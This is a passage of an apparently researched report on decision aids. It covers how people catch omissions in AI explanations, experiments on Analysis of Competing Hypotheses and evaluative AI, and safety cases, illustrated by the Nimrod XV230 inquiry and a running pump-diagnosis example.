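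Readers may have flagged few omissions partly because they tolerated them, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. People often leave out obvious premises, and a reader who fills one in without effort has no reason to call it an error. Two people confirmed that nearly all the altered explanations contained the intended error, but a real gap in the logic can still be harmless. To distinguish omissions that readers tolerate from those they miss, an experiment would need to leave out false premises in some explanations and trivially true ones in others.

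People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed one gave it 1.99. Noticing an error may have lowered their trust. But everyone answered the error question first, and people who had just reported a mistake may have felt awkward about then expressing trust. People who disliked a verdict may also have looked harder for a mistake in the reasoning. In ordinary use nobody asks whether the reasoning contains an error, so even 39.4% may overstate how many people would notice one.

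Confident wording made people less likely to report an error than hedged wording did (40.5% of explanations versus 50.4%). These averages appear to include the sound explanations, because they are too low for the faulty ones alone. Confident wording may therefore have made people more reluctant to object to anything, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. However, the effect looked strongest for omissions.

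Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify errors in explanations from six models. It found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations, more often than any other error. Human checkers agreed with 92% of its classifications in a sample. The share depends on how much a good explanation has to spell out, and a strict judge could find an omission in almost any argument.

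None of this measures how often people notice a missing hypothesis. They would probably notice it less often than an omitted step, because it leaves no gap in the argument to prompt them, but this is a guess.

### What a drawing might change

A graph could make missing hypotheses harder to notice. Its author has already chosen the branches, and someone checking each box has less attention left for causes that have no box. A neat layout may also look more complete than a rambling paragraph. The fault tree results fit this, but they don't show that the drawing caused the effect, because Fischhoff and colleagues did not compare a pruned tree with a pruned list. The doctors saw only a list, and they also discounted unnamed diagnoses.

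A graph has a better chance of helping readers notice omitted steps. A Toulmin map with an empty slot for the warrant makes the gap visible, and readers may notice a long jump between two boxes that they would miss in prose, where a "therefore" can hide it. But the empty slot helps only if the program leaves it empty. A language model that has to fill every slot will write a plausible warrant, and the reader then has to judge whether it is true.

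An IBIS map with only one answer under its question comes closest to showing an empty slot where a hypothesis is missing. But if that answer is "worn bearing", adding one weak alternative may be enough to make the map look complete.

### Giving "other explanations" a number

A designer could add a node for unlisted explanations and assign it a probability. "All other problems" was such a node, and readers gave it a probability that was far too low by the standard of the full tree. The doctors' estimates for "none of the above" came closer. An "other" node with nothing listed under it is therefore weak protection against missing explanations, particularly for people who don't know the subject well.

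A maintenance department could supply the number instead of the reader by looking through its old recommendations and counting how often the real fault was missing from the graph. If that happened in 15 cases out of 100, the node on the next graph could start at 15%. This figure would reflect the assistant's record, and nobody would have to imagine what might be missing. It would be less reliable for a new type of pump or after an update to the assistant. The fault tree and diagnosis experiments covered only estimates that people made themselves, not whether readers would act on a number they were given.

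If the graph calculates the answer, as an ArgLLM's does, the number given to a node for other explanations may also not change the verdict. In the pump example, a node of this kind that attacks the recommendation would need a score above 0.75 to reverse the verdict. The formula treats a score of 0.15 as the strength of an argument, not as a 15% probability.

A technician can't tell where to look from a number, even a well-founded one. The number may be a good reason to inspect the pump before ordering parts, but it doesn't indicate that the shaft should be checked.

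### A checklist of standard causes

A list of common causes does suggest where to look. Of these experiments, the one with the long list of diagnoses comes closest to testing this remedy, and the list clearly changed what doctors thought. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with an unspecified "everything else".

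They did not show that the longer list made the doctors more accurate. People judge a possibility to be more likely when it is named, whether or not it deserves more attention, so a list full of rare faults could lead a crew to take apart working pumps. Showing how often each cause has occurred in the past beside its name might limit this. The longer list also has its own "other" category, which people will probably underestimate too.

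For new or complicated systems, a list of *ways* to overlook a cause might work better than a list of causes. Slovic and colleagues collected several from real accidents and near misses. One is forgetting that a single event can disable several safeguards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for the separate safety systems ran close together, so one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Another is considering each part without considering how the parts affect one another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. A crew could ask of any graph whether one cause might explain several of its nodes. For the pump, that question could lead them to the shaft, which may have caused both the present vibration and the fault two years ago.

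### Asking another model for rivals

A second model could look for what the first one left out. Park and colleagues tested six models as checkers, but the only omissions they tested were missing steps. The models caught 30% to 68% of these, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. The results depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request.

| Request to the checking model | Omissions caught | False alarms on sound explanations |
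|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| Request that lists the types of error | 79% | 20% |
| Request aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

Listing the types of error more than doubled detection without adding false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions caught a few more but raised many more false alarms. If ten of 100 explanations omitted a step, about 30% of the objections would be justified with the list of error types, but only about 17% with the request about omissions.

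Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much. In one test, a model caught an omission 28.4% of the time. Five independent attempts would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once, but the model's five attempts caught only 42%. When it missed an omission, it usually missed it every time. A different model might help more if it doesn't have the same blind spots, but Kohli's nine judges often shared them.

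Naming rival hypotheses is easier in one respect, because the model doesn't have to decide whether anything is missing. It only has to list what else could make a pump vibrate, and a capable model will probably mention misalignment. But it will also produce rivals when the original graph was already complete, and support theory suggests that each one, however weak, will take some probability away from the recommendation. The useful measure is therefore whether the crew reaches the right diagnosis more often, not how many new causes the model lists.

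### Asking the technician first

The last option is to ask people for their own hypotheses before they see the graph. If a diagram makes its own branches easy to think of and others harder, a technician who has already written "shaft?" on a pad has some protection. Russo and Kolzow's finding on availability makes this plausible, but they had people come up with causes to study the bias and did not test whether doing so before seeing the diagram corrects it.

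Some of the experiments on AI explanations included a similar step. Participants who used Graphionale answered each puzzle before reading the reasons, and Spillner's participants made an initial prediction. But everyone in the Graphionale comparison answered first, so the comparison can't show what difference that made. Committing to one answer also differs from listing several. It might make people defend their first guess, whereas asking them for three possible causes gives them less to defend.

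Asking people to list causes first takes a minute or two per recommendation, and those short of time will be tempted to write "bearing" and move on. The list also depends on what they know. The mechanics allowed for more of the missing branches than the students did, and an experienced technician will presumably think of more causes than a trainee, who needs them most. A checklist or a second model could fill in what the trainee leaves out, as long as it appears after the trainee's own list. The crew would then have several possible causes and a graph that supports only one, and would still need a way to weigh the same evidence against all of them.

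## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: a table of evidence and rival explanations

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a method for weighing the same evidence against several explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, published it in 1999 to protect intelligence analysts from confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits existing beliefs. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the United States required its analysts to use structured techniques, and ACH is one of the best known.

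Most experiments have found that ACH doesn't make people more accurate. Some AI systems still use its basic idea, showing the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

### How the table works

The current version of ACH has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, which should exclude one another and cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Mark how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
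4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative marks in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that could mean something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

For the pump, the table might look like this:

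| Evidence | Worn bearing | Misaligned shaft |
|---|---|---|
| V: vibration has risen for three weeks | +1 | +1 |
| F: the pump vibrated like this two years ago, and its bearing was worn | +1 | +1 |
| T: the bearing's temperature is normal | −1 | +1 |
| Total of negative marks | −1 | 0 |

In the argument graph, V and F were the whole case for a new bearing. In the table, they don't help choose between the explanations, because a misaligned shaft could also explain both. When a graph is built around one recommendation, all the evidence that fits it counts as support, even if that evidence fits a rival equally well. The table makes this visible, but only if somebody has thought of the rival, which people often fail to do.

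But the table also leaves out reasoning that a graph can show. The mark for F under "misaligned shaft" depends on the claim that misalignment wears out bearings, and the table has no place for that claim. A reviewer who sees only "+1" can't tell why the technician chose it.

### When the less likely cause wins

ACH ignores how common each cause is. Suppose the maintenance records show that 90% of pumps with this kind of vibration have a worn bearing and 10% have a misaligned shaft. The temperature is normal in 40% of the pumps with a worn bearing and 80% of those with a misaligned shaft.

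Out of 100 such pumps, 36 have a worn bearing and a normal temperature (90 × 0.4), and 8 have a misaligned shaft and a normal temperature (10 × 0.8). A normal reading therefore lowers the probability of a worn bearing from 90% to about 82% (36 out of 44). ACH picks the misaligned shaft, even though a worn bearing is still by far the likelier cause.

A technician could add the records to the table as another item of evidence, scored −1 for the shaft. That would produce a tie, even if 99% of the pumps had worn bearings.

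The table also doesn't show whether pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose the crew enters normal temperatures from four different days as four rows. If the readings were independent given the cause, each would halve the odds of a worn bearing, and together they would lower its probability to 36%. If they all came from a sensor stuck at one value, the last three would add nothing to the first. The table shows −4 for the bearing and 0 for the shaft in both cases.

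People don't seem to correct for this on their own. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

The marks are also vague, so two analysts who agree completely about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose five items count mildly against one hypothesis, at −1 each, for a total of −5, and three count more strongly against another. An analyst who readily gives −2 will score the second hypothesis −6 and reject it, while one who saves −2 for extreme cases will score it −3 and prefer it.

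Heuer ignores positive marks because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. No temperature reading refutes the claim that this bearing is worn, so discarding the evidence in its favor makes little sense.

### Sixty clues about an explosion

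Cheikes, Brown and colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests of ACH in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004; later papers usually cite a 2008 article with the same title by Lehner and colleagues). Twenty-four employees of a research company judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The candidate causes were a crew member ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from static electricity, and a bomb that another crew member had planted.

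Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favored the ramming and the bomb, but the spark had the least evidence against it by the end. Half filled in an ACH table as they read, and the others did so only after the last round. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the three causes.

Both groups still put the ramming first. The spark finished with an average of 32 points in the ACH group and 29 in the other. But the participants didn't entirely share the researchers' view of the evidence, so their ranking may not have been a mistake.

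The researchers also measured whether people rated new evidence more favorably when it supported a cause they already believed in. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, but this difference was not significant.

The result for beginners is the most encouraging for ACH, but it comes from 12 people, only five of whom worked without the table. The statistical test also treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as independent. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH led to better answers.

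### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on a problem with a calculable answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), 12 clues about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and how common each trait was in each tribe.

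If the clues are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The clues alone fit the first and third tribes about equally well. The third has a higher probability because it is six times as large, and ACH does not include this kind of information.

A 2018 analysis of the same experiment covered the probabilities that the analysts gave. The table combines the two sets of results.

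| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error for each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

The differences in the use of tribe sizes and in matching conclusions were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy and in the totals were not. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that ACH didn't help, but not that it makes people less accurate.

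ACH did help analysts recognise which clues were informative. Their ratings of the clues' usefulness correlated on average at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But analysts in the ACH group who rated the clues well were not noticeably more accurate than those who rated them badly. Perhaps they identified the right evidence but didn't make good use of it in the scoring.

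This study mainly tested Heuer's rules rather than tables in general, because 14 of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a table with hypotheses as columns without being told to.

### Rescaling and averaging

Two simple calculations, made after the analysts had finished, did reduce their errors. The first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so five points are subtracted from each. Across all 50 analysts, this adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each estimate by the total instead reduced it to 13.

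The other calculation averaged the adjusted estimates of several people. Averaging all 50 cut the error to 9 points, a 61% reduction overall, and groups of three achieved much of the benefit.

These gains look less impressive beside some very simple strategies. Someone who ignored all the information and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by an average of 13.5 points. Someone who ignored the 12 clues and repeated the tribes' population shares would have been wrong by an average of 9.5 points. That is almost as good as the adjusted average of 50 analysts, though it would have meant picking the wrong tribe. Rescaling and averaging still take little effort and are worth doing. Averaging also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it didn't do for randomly generated estimates. But the evidence comes from a single problem with one set of correct probabilities.

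### Vaguer evidence and a different layout

Because real evidence seldom comes with exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about graffiti that described the evidence in words. In each case, the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, with a verdict such as "likely", and two informants rated for reliability. Participants first stated what probabilities these descriptions meant to them, so the researchers could compare each person's later judgments with that person's own interpretations.

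The cases came in pairs that swapped "gang member" and "street artist" but were otherwise equivalent, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. On average, people's answers were off from this by 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a borderline statistically significant difference. The two groups were about equally far from what Bayes' rule implied, and both gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

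ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a claim is no more reliable than a coin toss, it should count equally for both hypotheses. In the ACH users' tables, such a claim had about 30% of the effect of a completely reliable one. The comparison group didn't fill in tables, so it may have made the same mistake.

According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH also failed to reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario or to stop the order of the evidence from affecting people's interpretations.

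The table's layout may be part of the problem. In an experiment published in 2024, 161 students and staff at a British university saw 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. Counting only the supporting evidence favored hypothesis A, while counting the opposing evidence, or both kinds, favored B. Most people chose A when they saw a normal ACH table or text, but most chose B when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns. Reading across a row may make it easier to consider all the evidence about one hypothesis together. This result comes from only one task, but the change would be easy to try.

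A companion study suggests that the bias ACH is meant to correct may be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. Of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets without ACH training, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% seemed to count only evidence in favor, and 15% only evidence against. When the credibility of the evidence changed enough to favor the other hypothesis, nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their choice. Only a third of those who seemed to count only evidence against changed theirs, but that group had just nine people.

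### Training, realism and the written record

A defender of ACH could object that these experiments tested the method badly. The British analysts had half a day of training, and only five of the 25 followed the rule to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. The Canadians had a one-slide overview and instructions as they went. In a 2020 experiment by Maegherman and colleagues, only about a third of the law students who had learned ACH reported using the table.

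More training would probably make people follow the steps more closely, but might not make them more accurate. Most of the British analysts who broke the rule did so by counting evidence on both sides, which is more sensible than what they had been taught. Britain's defence handbook departs from Heuer in a similar way. Analysts using it score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and add up the scores.

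The tasks were also unrealistic. The captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to worry about lies. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to do better with messier evidence when it fails with neat evidence. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the instructions named all four tribes, so the experiment barely tested the step of listing hypotheses. That step may be the most valuable in ACH, since it could make an analyst with one favorite explanation look for others.

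Another argument for ACH is that it leaves a record, which Heuer believed could show colleagues exactly where they disagree. If one technician marks the normal temperature as −2 for the bearing and another marks it as 0, they know what to discuss. A reviewer could have noticed that nine of the British analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables. Dhami and colleagues see this inconsistency as a weakness because it makes the source of an error hard to find, but without the tables a reviewer might not have known that anything was wrong.

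None of these experiments tested whether reviewers could find mistakes in somebody else's table. The closest evidence that Dhami and colleagues report comes from Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015), who studied 20 students. Some of the students used a version of ACH that also recorded premises and critical questions. Those students stated their assumptions more explicitly and their reasoning was easier to repeat, but the study didn't establish that their conclusions were more accurate.

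### Evidence without a recommendation

Most AI decision aids recommend an option and then explain why. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The user chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. A technician who suspected the shaft could ask about it, even if the assistant would have recommended a new bearing. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates the idea with a website that uses images of skin to show evidence for and against different diagnoses.

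Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculated the evidence with a formula called the weight of evidence:

weight = log (probability of the evidence if h is true ÷ probability if h is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis h, and a negative weight counts against it. The normal temperature has a weight of log (0.4 ÷ 0.8), or −0.69, for the worn-bearing hypothesis. The starting odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the bearing contribute log 9, or 2.20. The sum is 1.50, which corresponds to the correct probability of 82%. The formula avoids ACH's mistake as long as the user also sees the starting odds. If the screen shows only the weights, the technician may still make that mistake.

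Participants judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high, using six facts about it. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about that price. The other two groups didn't see the prediction. The second saw the same evidence as the first, and the third saw the evidence about all three prices. The third group made the most accurate judgments and followed the AI's mistakes less than the group that saw its prediction, though it also rejected slightly more of the AI's correct answers.

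This is a good result for evaluative AI, but the study's conditions suited it. The researchers balanced their data so that each price range was equally common, which made starting odds unimportant. The third group also saw evidence about three price ranges while the others saw evidence about only one, so the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the lack of a recommendation.

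Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimates and the actual outcomes. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
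|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on both sides, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The last row shows the version closest to Miller's proposal. It had the worst average score, but the differences in score were not statistically significant, and each person made only four estimates. People in that group had to ask for the evidence, and only 63% of them opened it for every individual, so it couldn't help the others with at least one individual.

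The task may also have been too simple to show what evaluative AI can do. It had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and nobody could overlook a third possibility. The AI was also not much better than the participants working alone.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that the design of an AI aid affected how much evidence people wanted but not how accurately they judged. The 290 participants decided whether some of the words in each set of 16 shared a given theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants got its recommendation, with or without further help, while others explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation.

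Overall accuracy was similar in every group, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence than people without AI before saying that a theme was present. Those who only explored the evidence didn't differ significantly from people without AI. They took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. In criminal investigations, which inspired their task, it could lead to more false accusations. But people without AI were already extremely cautious. Their average criterion, c, was about 1.2, where 0 means no leaning towards either answer, and the recommendations lowered it by only 0.2 to 0.3. A lower threshold might help a maintenance crew that is too slow to suspect a fault.

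### When a language model fills in the marks

Language models can now do the tedious part of ACH. An analyst enters two or more competing claims, and the tool in *GroundWork* finds relevant evidence in a set of documents and marks whether each item supports, attacks or is neutral towards each claim. It lists first the items that best distinguish between the claims. The analyst can overrule a mark or temporarily set an item aside to see what changes.

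In one demonstration, the model uses five public reports to assess whether the United States can or cannot end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Much of the evidence, such as the reliance on China, describes conditions that both sides accept, so it doesn't favor either answer. Someone building a graph around "cannot" could have made an impressive case from the same facts. The analyst concludes that the reports don't settle the question and lists what to watch for, mainly whether new factories can expand fast enough.

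Another example in *GroundWork* shows how a count of evidence can mislead. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the model finds 16 supporting items and only four opposing ones. But 12 of the 16 come from four studies of mice, while a large trial in people found no additional benefit. Coloring the items by source shows which ones come from the same study. In a legal example, setting aside one report removes half of the supporting evidence. Users can therefore check whether items depend on the same source, but they have to think of doing so.

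These are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often the model's marks are correct or whether they help people reach better conclusions. Four professionals also gave their opinions after a guided tour. Helping users identify missing evidence is left for future versions. The model can suggest further claims to test, but nobody has measured whether it suggests the right ones. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models discover hypotheses, includes ACH as one of its techniques. It also includes techniques better suited to finding new possibilities, such as imagining the situation from each key actor's point of view.

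The professionals' main reservation was that knowing which side an item supports doesn't tell you how much weight to give it. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs lower-court rulings, and the immunologist didn't treat papers that had not yet passed peer review as established evidence. A table that gives each item one row and one mark leaves the reader to judge how much each should count.

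## Safety cases: when a documented argument gives false assurance

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965. It extended the requirement to offshore oil after fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* recounts. The organisation that runs the system must make the case, because it should know the system best, and a regulator or independent adviser may challenge it.

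The organisation therefore chooses both the conclusion and the evidence, much as an AI system does when it justifies its own recommendation. The loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 shows that this can fail badly even when someone independent has signed the safety case.

### The pump in Goal Structuring Notation

Companies presented safety arguments almost entirely in prose until researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. In its basic form, GSN is an argument graph with support edges but no attack edges. *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), from the safety case for a British combat aircraft, explains the elements. Goals are claims, which the author divides into sub-goals until each rests on evidence. A strategy explains how the author divided a goal. Other elements record assumptions,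 justifications and the context in which a goal applies.

Suppose the crew has replaced the pump's bearing and must now show that the pump is safe to restart.

| Node | Type | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | goal | The pump is acceptably safe to restart |
| S1 | strategy, below G1 | Deal separately with each hazard in the hazard log |
| G2 | goal, below S1 | The risk that the bearing seizes is acceptably low |
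| E1 | evidence, below G2 | Load test certificate for the new bearing |
| A1 | assumption, beside S1 | The hazard log lists every significant hazard |

A full version would have a goal for every hazard in the log. If nobody has thought of the misaligned shaft, the log won't include it, and every other box can be correct while the new bearing wears out. A1 at least gives a reviewer a sentence to dispute, which the earlier pump graph did not, but the reviewer still has to think of the shaft.

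The evidence in a safety case can also have gaps. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* gives a real safety-case fragment whose goal is to show that an industrial press can close unexpectedly only if a component fails. Part of the evidence comes from a fault tree, and readers of fault trees are poor at noticing missing branches.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, entered a compartment in the fuselage and ignited on the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they couldn't reach it and no automatic system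 covered that area.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the safety case.

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the compartment | Detection and suppression systems reduced the risk | Neither existed there |
| Cross-feed duct | In use only when starting the engines | Routinely in use throughout flights |
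| Insulation on the hot-air ducts | Kept the surface cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, was in poor condition in some areas and missing in others |
| Fuel couplings | One leak per million flying hours | About 30 leaks a year in 1988 |

Someone could have found the first error by looking at the aircraft, and the people who flew it would have known about the second. Someone could have found the last with arithmetic alone. If the leak rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night.

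The safety case also missed the route that the fuel probably took. A valve just in front of the compartment could release fuel during refuelling, and earlier flights had shown that fuel running back along the outside of the fuselage could re-enter through joints and seals. The valve and the duct probably both worked as designed on the day of the accident, so showing that each part was reliable would not have revealed the danger of having them so close together.

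The safety case did include the danger of a fire from the duct, as hazard H73. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. The ministry's project team later classified H73 as "tolerable".

### What the signatures were worth

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to provide independent advice. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Parallel Project Training's reprint of Haddon-Cave's executive summary, explains why neither QinetiQ nor the project team caught the errors.

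At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team, which had delegated the work to a relatively junior person, signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

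A signature on a safety case is evidence that an aircraft is safe only if the person who signed would probably have refused to sign for an unsafe one. Suppose 90% of aircraft are safe and reviewers approve 99% of the safety cases for safe aircraft. The value of their approval then depends on how often they also approve unsafe aircraft.

| Unsafe aircraft that reviewers approve | Probability that an approved aircraft is safe |
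|---|---|
| 95% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 97.8% |

In the first row, approval adds less than half a percentage point to the 90% we could assume without a review, but the approved document looks the same in all three rows. A second signature adds little if the second signatory relies on the first, just as extra model judges add little when they make the same mistakes.

The evidence was also hard to reach. The full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, and operators at the Nimrod's base didn't know it existed. A reference to a report can reassure readers who have no way to open it.

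The executive summary blames factual errors, rushed work and unread reports, and doesn't mention how BAE laid out the argument. Elsewhere, Haddon-Cave lists "outsized" GSN charts among the faults common to military safety cases, but not as a cause of this accident. Nimrod is therefore evidence about documented arguments in general. A GSN chart with the same false statement about fire suppression would have been just as misleading.

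### Arguing towards a known answer

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This made the safety case seem like paperwork to confirm what everyone already knew. But British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so the first 20 years of flying gave no evidence about the danger the equipment introduced.

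The engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). One of her objections is that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias. According to Andrew Rae in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she has also suggested that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of opposing them.

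In reply, Peter Ladkin asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to the same mailing list, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that the writer sees no systematic bias among safety case assessors. This is one person's experience, and people who share a bias may not notice it. Still, if the bias exists, it probably isn't limited to safety cases.

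Hobbs (2015) is much more pessimistic, arguing in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take a position in between. They consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases but reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development.

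The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. It adds that Haddon-Cave's Nimrod report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That is a little misleading, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them itself, make them more focused, and rename them "risk cases". The name might help a little, since it draws the author's attention to what could go wrong.

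### Fallacies in three real safety cases

A safety case can be a bad argument even when every statement in it is true. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases, two of them preliminary. Two members of the team reviewed the cases independently, then agreed on which of their objections were justified.

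| Subject of the safety case | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Air traffic control across Europe | two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing nuclear waste in Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(Reviewer A raised a third objection to the nuclear waste case, but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was valid.)

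One example from the first safety case shows how a well-structured argument can look stronger than it is. The claim is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Four premises are given in support, but only one is about validity. The other three state that various parts of the training have been specified, which would be equally true of bad training.

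The reviewers agreed less than the table suggests. The first safety case used one bad inference 15 times. Reviewer B flagged every instance, while reviewer A flagged a few and ignored the rest. If that inference is counted once, the two reviewers found 15 different problems, and it was the only one they both found.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the air traffic control case, reviewer B found four of the ten fallacies that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies, then B's eight would imply a total of 20, six of which neither reviewer noticed. This calculation assumes that the two reviewers' chances of finding a fallacy were unrelated. They probably weren't, because A had more experience with logic and found types of fallacy that B did not, so the true number could be quite different. An organisation that relies on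 a single reviewer can't make this estimate.

The table can't show whether diagrams contain more fallacies than text or make fallacies easier to find, because the three cases also differed in subject, length and quality. Both reviewers thought the nuclear waste case was the most convincing. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, but to test whether a list of fallacies helps reviewers rather than whether diagrams do. To compare the formats, an experiment would need to present the same safety argument as GSN and as text, with the same planted flaws, much as Graphionale did with puzzles.

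The Military Aviation Authority summarises warnings about diagrams from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York. Complex, colorful charts can dazzle both the people who draw them and the people who read them, and they make it easy to gloss over awkward details. For example, an author can write "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in one box and refer the reader to the hazard log. If BAE had done this, the box would have looked the same whether 40% of the hazards were open or none were. Kelly's warnings come from experience rather than an experiment, but a program could easily address this one by showing the number of open hazards in the box.

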